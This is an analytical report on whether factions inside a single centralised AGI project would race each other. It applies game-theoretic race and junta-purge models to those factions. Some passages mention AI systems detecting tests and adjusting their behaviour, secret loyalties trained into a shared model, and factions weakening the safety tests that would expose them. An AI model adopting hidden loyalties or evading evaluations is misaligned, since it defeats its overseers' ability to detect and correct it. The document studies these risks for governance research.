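# Rivalry inside a single group that controls advanced AI, and whether it recreates a race

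## The question, and what counts as a race inside one group

A handful of companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Many who study this competition, and some who take part in it, believe it makes the technology more dangerous, since a developer that stops to check its work may lose to one that does not. A common proposal is therefore to put the most advanced AI under one company, one government or one coalition of governments, so that nobody is left to race against. But a single project would still contain divisions, directors, ministers and perhaps member states, and control of the whole may be worth more to each of them than anything they could have won as outsiders. They might compete for that control with the same hurry, concealment and neglect of safety that the project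 was meant to end.

People inside the leading companies now describe the existing race bluntly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to a race with OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the same few days, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. Such insiders mostly ask for outside restraint on all developers at once. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, instead wants the state to take over the companies, arguing that such a dangerous technology should not be left to oligarchs.

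Two detailed designs most clearly express the hope that one project would end the race. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a coalition of mostly democratic countries that would ban the training of frontier AI outside the project. He argues that this monopoly could reduce racing and leave room to advance capability more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but sees one clear advantage if it does. The government could set a single list of danger signs that force a halt, without worrying that a less careful company would ignore the list and pull ahead.

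### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is an early attempt to compare the two arrangements point by point. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation, and describe it as a rough note. In the paper, "Western" mostly means American.

Hadshar and Davidson say the obvious benefit of a single project is that it would have no Western competitor. Competition gives companies a reason to build capabilities quickly, perhaps a strong enough reason to neglect safety. But they give three reasons the benefit may be smaller than it looks. First, governments could regulate several projects so that they race less. Second, competition also encourages some kinds of care, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell to customers who may prefer a safer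 product. A merger would remove those pressures too. Third, teams inside the single project might race each other, though Hadshar and Davidson mention this in only one sentence and don't explain how it would happen or estimate how large the effect would be.

A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power should speed up American work, and a larger lead would let the project go slowly later. However, China might centralise in response, and a national project would probably bring more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most. The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but foreign spies would have a stronger motive to attack it, and to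 do so early. A large enough project would also have more staff and buildings through which secrets could leak.

Hadshar and Davidson are more definite about the concentration of power. A merger gives the surviving project more resources and removes the outside experts who had the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitor, the project has little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else falls further behind. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several projects could, because a government has limited attention and only one president. All this raises the risk of a coup, partly because insiders could more easily install a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or faction. Designers could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival",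 and its leaders could abandon them more easily than a company can get rid of its competitors.

They find the overall effect very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also list ways they might be wrong, and one bears directly on rivalry inside the project. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people do, so they count a reduction in racing as a modest gain. Somebody with a higher estimate would count it as a large gain, and would have more reason to ask whether the reduction is real. If teams inside the project race each other, part of the gain disappears while the concentration of power remains.

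In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, published a few months earlier, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) gives a reason to expect such contests. He compares a single successful project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which could give its owner mastery over everyone else. He suggests that an organisation with that much power may attract people who seek power and will try to control it. He adds that the expectation of power is enough. The contest could therefore begin while the project is still hiring, years before the AI that makes it worthwhile exists. He also thinks that great power corrupts people chiefly by insulating them from the social pressures that keep most of them decent, and that the same is true of organisations. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and he grants that high safety standards might be harder to agree on if development were spread across many projects. Because he argues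 from general knowledge of people and institutions, without cases or measurements, the essay supports the claim that ambitious people will come. It doesn't show what they will do once inside, where they may have as much reason to obstruct colleagues as to outrun them.

The prize for winning such a contest could be enormous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government, in which case the largest shareholders of a private project would hold world power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, a related objection to those who want America to win in order to prevent a lasting foreign tyranny.

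### What makes a rivalry a race

Every large organisation has ambition and infighting, but most of it resembles a race only loosely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a usable definition for states and companies: an actor races to AGI when its decisions about AI development aim mainly at getting there before others do. A race in this sense has a definite end point, so countries do not race for GDP. Losing is much less frightening if the winner does not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The case for racing also depends on some other actor racing now or soon.

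Race dynamics are the incentives that such a situation creates for rivals to go faster, hide their progress and spend less on safety, because each fears losing to another. An external race takes place between separate organisations or states. An internal race takes place between factions, agencies or individuals inside one controlling group. A faction is a set of insiders who act together to gain power or resources from other insiders. Concentrated AI power means that one group controls the most capable AI and has no outside rival of similar strength. Few published plans would achieve this. The single Western project that Hadshar and Davidson discuss would still face China, and so would MacAskill's coalition if China declined to join. In a project like that, it would be hard to tell whether people were hurrying because of China or because of rivals inside the project.

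According to Rendall and colleagues, an external race shortens the time available for safety work, takes resources from it, promotes secrecy, and encourages programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems. These effects can also serve as tests of whether rivalry inside a group amounts to a race.

Haste means that insiders begin, finish or release work sooner than they would have without an internal rival. Secrecy means that they keep progress or problems from each other, from their superiors or from the people responsible for safety. Secrecy towards outsiders is routine in a classified project, so only concealment between insiders counts. Cuts to safety are the most serious of the effects and often the hardest to see. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI that has escaped control, collects concerns about such cuts in the external race: quietly raised risk thresholds,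 new models without published safety evaluations, and safeguards that developers switched off between one model and the next. Some companies have openly reserved the right to make such cuts. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in 2025 Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

A struggle for power may meet one of these tests and fail the others. Two directors who veto each other's budgets are bitter rivals, but they slow the project down. Two laboratories under one ministry may hurry and hide their results while both keep to the safety rules, because the ministry inspects them. Conflict inside a ruling group is therefore weak evidence of a race unless people are also speeding up, hiding things from each other or dropping precautions.

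Cuts to safety matter because developers cannot reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. They train it with rewards that only approximate what they want, so a capable system may find an unintended way to earn them. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, as Rendall and colleagues explain, and the difference may show only after release. A system whose goals differ from the intended ones is called misaligned. Testing catches some misalignment, but advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

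Misalignment makes loss of control more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states explicitly that people may also cede control passively, without any system working to undermine it. An internal race could lead to either outcome, even without an enemy abroad. A faction might skip the tests that would have exposed a misaligned system, or it might hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals that were doing the same.

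### Three forms of internal rivalry

How insiders compete depends largely on whether they share one frontier (the most capable AI that a developer has) or each build their own.

In parallel programmes, each faction develops its own frontier model. For example, the army and a civilian ministry of the same state might each train a model in their own data centres, knowing that the head of government will adopt one and close the other. This is the closest case to a race between companies, because a single decision ends both the contest and the loser's programme, and each side gains by hiding its methods from the other.

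In other cases there is a single frontier, and the factions struggle over who controls it. A deputy director might win over the few engineers who hold the access keys and lock the director out. MacAskill's design includes safeguards against this kind of struggle between states. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres, so the other founding members would need some protection in case it tried to seize the project once AGI existed. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, he would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders so that no one could use the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

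When all factions draw on the same frontier model, faster research helps every one of them, so any hurry would more likely be to seize control before the others do. Factions can also misuse safety measures against each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow even junior technical staff to halt a training run immediately, but she concedes that somebody might use this power to sabotage the project under the guise of a safety concern. She would therefore require senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour.

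Insiders may also compete for the favour of a ruler who controls the frontier and hands out posts and budgets. For example, one division head might promise a new system by the summer, and another might win the computer chips by promising it by the spring. Neither is trying to seize anything, and the contest has no fixed end, since the ruler can reopen it every year. The danger is that rivals will promise too much and hide their doubts about safety, because admitting them looks slow. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a similar bias inside a state project even without an ambitious ruler, because staff will disagree about how dangerous a model is and, without strong safeguards, the project's incentives will favour those who are less cautious.

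These forms can occur together or one after another. For example, a ruler who sets up two parallel programmes encourages them to compete for the ruler's favour, and if the ruler later merges them, the two staffs may fight over the shared model.

### Where evidence can come from

No group has yet fully held concentrated AI power, so nobody has observed how the members of such a group compete. Little has been written on the question either. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a centralised project to prepare for "internal power grabs", but her study does not cover the wider risks of concentrated power. MacAskill's design is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and Forethought does not currently plan to continue the line of research behind most of that series. Some work on AI-enabled coups, including Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, examines concentration of power within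 a leading project as well as between projects. An answer still has to rest mostly on evidence about other things.

Formal models of races and of ruling groups let researchers vary one condition at a time, such as the number of rivals or the value of the prize, and work out when skimping on safety gives a player an advantage. The results hold for players who behave as the model assumes. Experiments can check some of those assumptions by giving people or AI agents the same task with and without a rival. This comparison makes cause and effect much easier to establish, though no experimenter can offer a prize comparable to control of a state.

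Historical cases involve real stakes. Governments have run competing weapons programmes, ruling groups have fought over successions, and the records sometimes show who hurried and who hid what. But there are few cases, and the most tempting ones are nuclear, which calls for caution. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. A bomb programme also had a fairly clear finish line, which AI development may lack. Statistical studies of single-party states cover far more people, all seeking promotion from the same leadership, and are most useful for understanding how rivals compete for a ruler's favour. But they measure how officials behave, and applying their findings to AI laboratories requires a large extrapolation.

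Reports from today's AI companies and governments cover the relevant technology and often the people who would staff a single project. Their weakness is that the external race is still going on, so a rushed release may result more from pressure by a competitor than by a colleague. Only scenarios describe a single group that has won and has no outside rival left, and their writers have to decide for themselves how the winners would treat each other.

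## Models of AI races applied to rivals inside one project

Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of the race to advanced AI. The players are usually companies or states, and each gains by finishing first, but a catastrophe would ruin them all. The models can also apply to two divisions of one ministry if the divisions face the same choices and payoffs. In that case, the models help to identify which features of the rivalry make it dangerous and whether a merger would remove them. The models assume that players calculate their best move exactly, which people in race experiments may not do.

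### How much the loser minds losing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

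If the winner avoids a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the losing team's enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at 0.4 a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

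Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team will win, but only if it keeps its safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. Let Δ be its lead in capability and e the enmity between teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better by overtaking when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

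With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Losing gives it the same expected payoff (0.6 times 0.5), so it leaves its safety unchanged. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the lead is the same.

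It is unclear which of these figures better fits the enmity between insiders. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. This is plausible, since members of one project may own shares in the same company or belong to the same party, and engineers whose programme closes can often move to the one that survives. However, a merger also increases what the winner controls. In some ruling groups, the losers of a power struggle are imprisoned or killed, so an official may fear a colleague's victory more than a foreign rival's.

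Such a person could have enmity above 1, meaning they would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyze it. In their game, enmity above 1 would not make the leader any more careless than enmity of 1 does, because at 1 the runner-up has already dropped every precaution. But the game does not include sabotage, and someone who prefers a disaster has a reason to wreck the project.

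A project could try to lower enmity by treating its losers well. Bova and colleagues add a version of this to the same model, in which every company promises in advance to give a share of its profits to good causes if it wins. If the winner gives away half, and everyone values the gift as highly as their own victory, effective enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety would double to 0.4. If everyone values the gift 60 per cent as highly as their own victory, safety rises only to 0.32. Inside a project, the equivalent might be a guarantee that the losing faction keeps half of the senior posts.

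The promise would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues concede that a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. A faction that controls the only advanced AI would have even less to fear from a court, so enforcement would depend on whether other insiders could band together against it, which is a question for models of ruling coalitions.

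Armstrong and colleagues also find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Rivals inside one project usually know more about each other's work than competing companies do, which would make their race more dangerous. However, the result depends on each team choosing its level of safety once, without being able to respond to what its rival does.

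The race model fits parallel programmes best, since each team builds its own AI. It fits poorly when factions struggle over one shared AI, because they have no separate capabilities to compare. A "lead" would then have to mean something else, such as more allies or better access to the computers.

### Dividing one budget among more rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

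They also find that above a critical number of companies, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a rival's catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. A division head who doubts the whole project is in much the same position, since resigning wouldn't protect them from a colleague's mistake.

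The assumption of a fixed pool arguably suits a single project better than an industry, because companies can raise more money when a race intensifies, whereas divisions share one budget and one stock of chips. A director who splits the chips among three competing teams creates a situation that closely resembles the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model. In their model, giving the teams more chips always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number it also makes the outcome safer, because the teams can increase both speed and safety.

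The assumption that companies choose their own safety spending fits divisions of one project less well, because a director can give each division a safety budget that it cannot spend on anything else. That would remove the choice that produces the result, provided the director could recognize capability research labeled as safety research.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that more rivals can mean less danger, and that two is the most dangerous number. Each player in the model develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how loosely to restrain it. A looser restraint makes the technology more powerful in the competition that follows. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restraint that anyone chooses, and rises as that restraint gets looser. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore gives up power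 without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium (where no player gains by changing course alone) everyone is equally loose.

The temptation to loosen safety further is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0 for a single developer, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. It falls after two because, with more players, loosening safety slightly is less likely to change who wins. This pattern holds only if the player keenest to win would gain less from victory than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, Polborn's condition implies more temptation with three players than with two.

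The two papers reach different conclusions about the effect of adding a third or fourth rival, partly because they treat safety differently. In Polborn's model, restraint means giving up only power, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies must fund safety from a limited budget. But both find more danger with two rivals than with a single developer. A merged project therefore gets the safety benefit of a single developer only if it acts as one, and two factions with their own programmes may be enough to lose that benefit.

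Polborn also finds that how much restraint players show in equilibrium depends only on the player who most wants to win. Nine cautious division heads would not make up for a tenth who wanted power badly, because the nine would have to match the tenth or fall behind. This strengthens Cotton-Barratt's worry about the kind of person a powerful project attracts. Unlike Polborn's players, the nine could dismiss the tenth, but they would have to do so before the tenth's programme became strong enough to block the dismissal.

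### When rivals can slow down together

The players in these models choose only once, whereas real rivals watch each other for years and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when two companies would voluntarily adopt pacing, that is, advance capability slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can happen only when the more advanced company's AI is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Both companies then face a hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or grows as the AI moves further ahead of safety knowledge. Until a catastrophe happens, a company's profits rise by α for each unit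 of its own progress and fall by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

Suppose both companies are exactly at the safety limit. If both race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its own progress helps and its rival's hurts. When the hazard is lower than this, both are better off racing than pacing, so permanent pacing cannot be sustained. If a company expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing to the pace of safety would reduce its profit growth by (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than that, the leader does better to slow down, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

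Between the two thresholds, both outcomes are possible. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, only racing is stable at a hazard below 0.5, and mutual racing stops being stable above 1. From 0.5 to 1, each company will do whichever it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh calculate this hazard as an average over the whole race. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds and so favours pacing. But if capability is already far enough ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

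Insiders who fight over a fixed prize resemble companies with β close to α, since one side's gain is nearly the other's loss. The lower threshold then falls almost to zero, while the upper one does not change. Pacing becomes possible at low levels of danger, but so does a race in which neither side gains on the other. The outcome therefore depends largely on what each faction expects the others to do. A single project can align these expectations more easily, because its factions attend the same meetings and a common superior can announce the pace. It can also punish a faction that breaks the agreement by cutting off its access to chips, whereas the companies' main threat in the model is to start racing too.

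The companies also agree on the size of the hazard, but insiders may well disagree about it, as Hastings-Woodhouse expects. A faction that believes the hazard is below the lower threshold would see no reason to pace, even if everyone else did.

#### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can see its rival's capability only after a delay, when the rival releases its model. A company that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole delay before anyone responds. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives that company a lead equal to three months of development at full speed, and its rival never fully catches up.

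Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, it can last only if the delay is short enough, and above the upper one it can last at any delay. Both sides may still race however short the delay is, so transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside companies to follow their unreleased models.

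This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases the danger. But the teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by adjusting a single choice before the race ends. Rivals with more ways to respond can use information to catch cheating early. Insiders who expect to work together for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's companies. In the last weeks before a seizure of power, they may be closer to Armstrong's teams, since there might be no later round in which to punish anyone.

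Rivals inside one organisation can still be slow to learn about each other's work. Secret state programmes often divide their staff into compartments so that a spy in one learns little about the others, and two divisions separated this way might know less about each other than two companies with public products. An inspector with access to both divisions would shorten the delay without giving either's staff access to the other.

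### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much faster rivals develop AI than they would under a common rule, and why. The paper covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

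Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. If one rule binds all three companies and maximises their joint payoff, a 0.25 per cent reduction is enough, because it only has to compensate them for waiting. When they race, each requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much.

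The difference has two sources. A catastrophe at one company would destroy what all three have, but each considers only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it adds 0.5 per cent to what a company demands. Competition for commercial leadership adds 7.5 per cent, because a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. Each year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under a common rule all three arrive together, so none can improve its odds by hurrying.

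Gan then removes each force in turn. The figure of 37 months below follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (three companies race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
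| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row consists mostly of assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and sets the strength of the contest so that three companies choose to race at the assumed speed. The other rows are results calculated from the same inputs. If full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

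The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that is due to the contest is even less certain. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent, which drops to 44 per cent if full speed carries only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. When Gan assumes a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, or a catastrophe probability below about 12 per cent, even the strongest contest does not make companies choose the assumed racing speed. The result that racing is faster than the common rule is much more robust than any of these percentages, but it still depends on delay improving safety. Without progress in safety research, companies would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

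The three companies in the model could represent three divisions of one project, each with its own frontier model. The prize would then be control of the project, and the results depend heavily on how large that prize is compared with what the losers keep. In the main version, a winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. If the winner gets only twice as much, the companies devote 8 per cent of their computing power to research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If the winner gets ten times as much, they devote 95 per cent, the most that the model allows, and the chance is 81 per cent. Together with the enmity calculation, which comes from a quite different model, these results suggest that factions would rush more in a project where the losers are left with nothing than in one where they keep good jobs.

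One cautious division could do little by itself. When a single company in Gan's model slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall is about a quarter of the one achieved when the same restraint binds everyone. A larger safety budget without a speed limit also leaves the risk high. With 25 per cent of computing power reserved for safety, the companies put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety budget.

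A single project's clearest advantage over an industry is that its head can order every division to keep to the same pace, with no treaty or antitrust exemption. Divisions would still be tempted to cheat because, as Gan notes, a secret advance improves the cheat's chances even when everyone else complies. The head of the project would also need to want a slow pace and to know how each division really used its chips.

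### What a shared frontier removes

Rivals inside a single project need not have separate frontiers. Gan considers a case in which every company publishes its capability findings as soon as it makes them, so all of them work from one frontier. No company can then get ahead by doing more research, because its discoveries advance its rivals as much as itself. Each company has the same one-in-three chance of winning the prize whatever it does.

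The hazard externality also disappears, because each company's research now affects both the common arrival date and the common hazard. If one company does slightly more research, it changes the timing by a third as much as if all three did, and it adds a third as much hazard. Each company therefore faces the same tradeoff as under the common rule, and all three slow to the 69-month pace without being ordered to.

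Gan writes about open publication by competing companies and warns that in practice it would fall short of the ideal, because releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A single project with one frontier model looks much closer to the ideal. It can share results internally without publishing them, and if the group really has concentrated AI power, no foreign rival is close enough to benefit from a leak. On this reasoning, a merger that pools the technology should end the technical race between its parts, which is a stronger argument for centralisation than that it reduces the number of competitors.

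But the result depends on what decides who wins. In Gan's model only arrival dates matter, so when everyone arrives together the winner is random and nobody can improve their odds. Rivals inside a project, however, can improve their odds of controlling it by working to obtain the access keys, the loyalty of the engineers or the support of the guards at the data centre.

The rivalry can survive under a small change to Gan's contest, one the paper doesn't make. In this version, the shared model is ready for everyone on the same date, but each faction needs some time of its own to prepare to take command. The shared date cancels out when two factions' chances are compared, while the difference in their preparation times remains. If the contest were as sensitive to the dates when factions are ready as it was to arrival dates, a faction that was ready a year earlier would have 2.5 times its rival's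 odds, the same advantage a company had from a year's technical lead. The sensitivity could easily be higher, because a faction that takes command can lock the others out, whereas a commercial leader can lose its customers to a later product.

Whether this contest is also a race in the harmful sense depends on how the factions prepare for it. Lobbying ministers or recruiting allies doesn't make AI more dangerous, however bitter the contest becomes. Training a secret loyalty into the shared model could, because the faction responsible would have a reason to weaken the tests that might find it, and those may be the same tests that find ordinary misalignment. Putting unchecked AI agents in charge of security or computer access to get ahead of rivals could also make AI more dangerous. In both cases the hazard externality would return, since every faction would bear the risk but only one would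 gain the advantage.

The date the shared model arrives can also matter, even if it is the same for everyone. A director who must retire in two years has a better chance of controlling the model if it arrives in 18 months than in 69, while the deputy who expects to succeed the director would prefer to wait. Because the factions' chances of winning add up to one, whatever some of them gain from an earlier date, the others lose. With a shared frontier, therefore, those who are strong now want to hurry and those who expect to be strong later want to wait, whereas separate frontiers give everyone a reason to hurry. The project's speed then depends on which of them decides how many chips go to research.

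A shared frontier may not stay shared. The team that trains a model has it before the rest of the project does, and even a few weeks' delay could matter near the end if the first faction to use it can take control. More seriously, one division could copy the weights and improve them in private. Its rivals would then have a reason to do the same, which would restart the technical race that pooling had ended. MacAskill's plan to divide the weights among the founding states would prevent any one state from using such a copy, but it wouldn't stop a group that held two thirds of the pieces.

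## Models of how ruling groups fight, purge and hold together

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas, the small groups that often govern after a coup, tend to shrink to one man. A majority can throw out the minority and divide what it had, and a majority of those left can then do the same. If he was right, a single AI project with several leaders would tend to end up with one, and everyone who joined it would have a reason to prepare for the final purge.

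Real dictatorships fit this prediction only partly. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) say that single-ruler regimes are a minority. Between 1950 and 1990, 80 to 90 per cent of dictatorships had at least one political party, and most had a legislature. These institutions are limited evidence of shared power, since a ruler without equals can keep a party for show. But Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of formal models of dictatorship, cite work by Newson and Trebbi, who consider "winner-take-all" a misleading description of these struggles. In many regimes, several factions share power for years because none can defeat the others.

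### Why a purge can stop

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin replied to Tullock in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). In their model, each member of a ruling group has some power, such as soldiers, votes or money. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest in a purge. The survivors then share the benefits of rule in proportion to their power. Members cannot make binding promises to spare an ally later.

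Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can expel the third. But if 3 and 4 expel 5, then 4 outweighs 3 and can expel 3 too. Member 3 foresees this and refuses to join the plot. The other two possible plots also fail because the weaker plotter would be left alone with a stronger one. The group of three is therefore stable even though its members don't trust each other.

The result depends on how far ahead the players look. If player 3 looks only one step ahead, joining the plot seems attractive because it raises 3's share of the benefits from a quarter to three sevenths. But player 4 then takes everything, so short-sighted players do end up under one-man rule, as Tullock predicted.

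If a fourth member with a power of 7.5 joins, the other three have a combined power of 12 and can expel the newcomer. They can do so safely because the group that remains is the stable one just described. The newcomer could offer the members with powers of 4 and 5 an alliance against the member with 3, and that group would be stable too. But those two would get smaller shares alongside such a powerful partner (24 and 30 per cent, compared with 33 and 42), so they prefer to expel the strongest member.

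Increasing its power to 11.5 would not protect the fourth member, because the other three have 12 combined and still gain from a purge. It could survive by giving up enough power to fall to 4.5. The member with 5 would then be the strongest of the four, and the members with 3, 4 and 4.5 would expel that member instead. Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief whom Stalin's other heirs arrested in 1953, may have been too strong in the same way.

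In an AI project, a division head who collects too many chips, access keys or loyal engineers gives the other heads a reason to combine against them. A head who understands this may give some of those resources up to look harmless. This is fairly reassuring, because heads who try to look harmless are doing nearly the opposite of racing.

### A sudden leap past the others

The incentive reverses if the fourth member can get far enough ahead before the others act. The table's last row extends the example beyond the cases Acemoglu and colleagues discuss.

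| Power of the fourth member (others have 3, 4 and 5) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 expel 5 |
| 7.5 | 3, 4 and 5 expel the fourth member |
| 11.5 | 3, 4 and 5 expel the fourth member |
| 12.5 | The fourth member outweighs the other three and rules alone |

A member with a power of 7.5 who expects a purge can therefore survive by cutting their power to 4.5, which secures 39 per cent of the benefits, or by quickly raising it above 12, which secures all of the benefits if it succeeds and nothing if the others notice in time. A member who cares only about their expected share will try to raise their power if the chance of success is above 39 per cent.

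That threshold falls if other members might sprint too. Suppose the fourth member thinks there is an even chance that a colleague will try and succeed. Waiting is then worth only about 20 per cent, so a sprint with a one-in-four chance of success looks better. Each member's suspicion makes the others willing to sprint at lower odds of success, which could start a race inside a stable group. The members would have to work fast and in secret, and they would want to avoid any safety test that might expose them.

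In the race models, a generous settlement for losers reduces enmity and makes rivals more careful. Within a single group, it can also encourage plotting. If a failed plotter keeps 20 per cent of the benefits, a sprint becomes worthwhile at a 24 per cent chance of success, down from 39 per cent. A project that wants to discourage sprints would have to be generous to people who lose an argument or a promotion, and much less generous to people it catches plotting. This would work only if insiders believed their colleagues could tell the two groups apart.

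Advanced AI matters in this example because it could make power grow much faster than it usually does in politics. To get from 7.5 to just past 12, a member's power must grow by about 60 per cent. A minister whose influence grows by a tenth each year would need five years, giving colleagues many chances to notice and join forces against the minister. If a faction's AI agents doubled its power every month, it would need only about three weeks, and colleagues who assessed each other once a month could miss the entire increase.

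The gain also has to be private. If better AI doubles everyone's power, the four members have 6, 8, 10 and 15, and the three weaker ones can still expel the strongest. This agrees with the shared-frontier result in Gan's race model, where insiders have no reason to hurry research that helps their rivals equally. But if a shared model controlled the locks, the accounts and the security cameras, a secret loyalty to one member would turn it into a private gain, perhaps in a single day.

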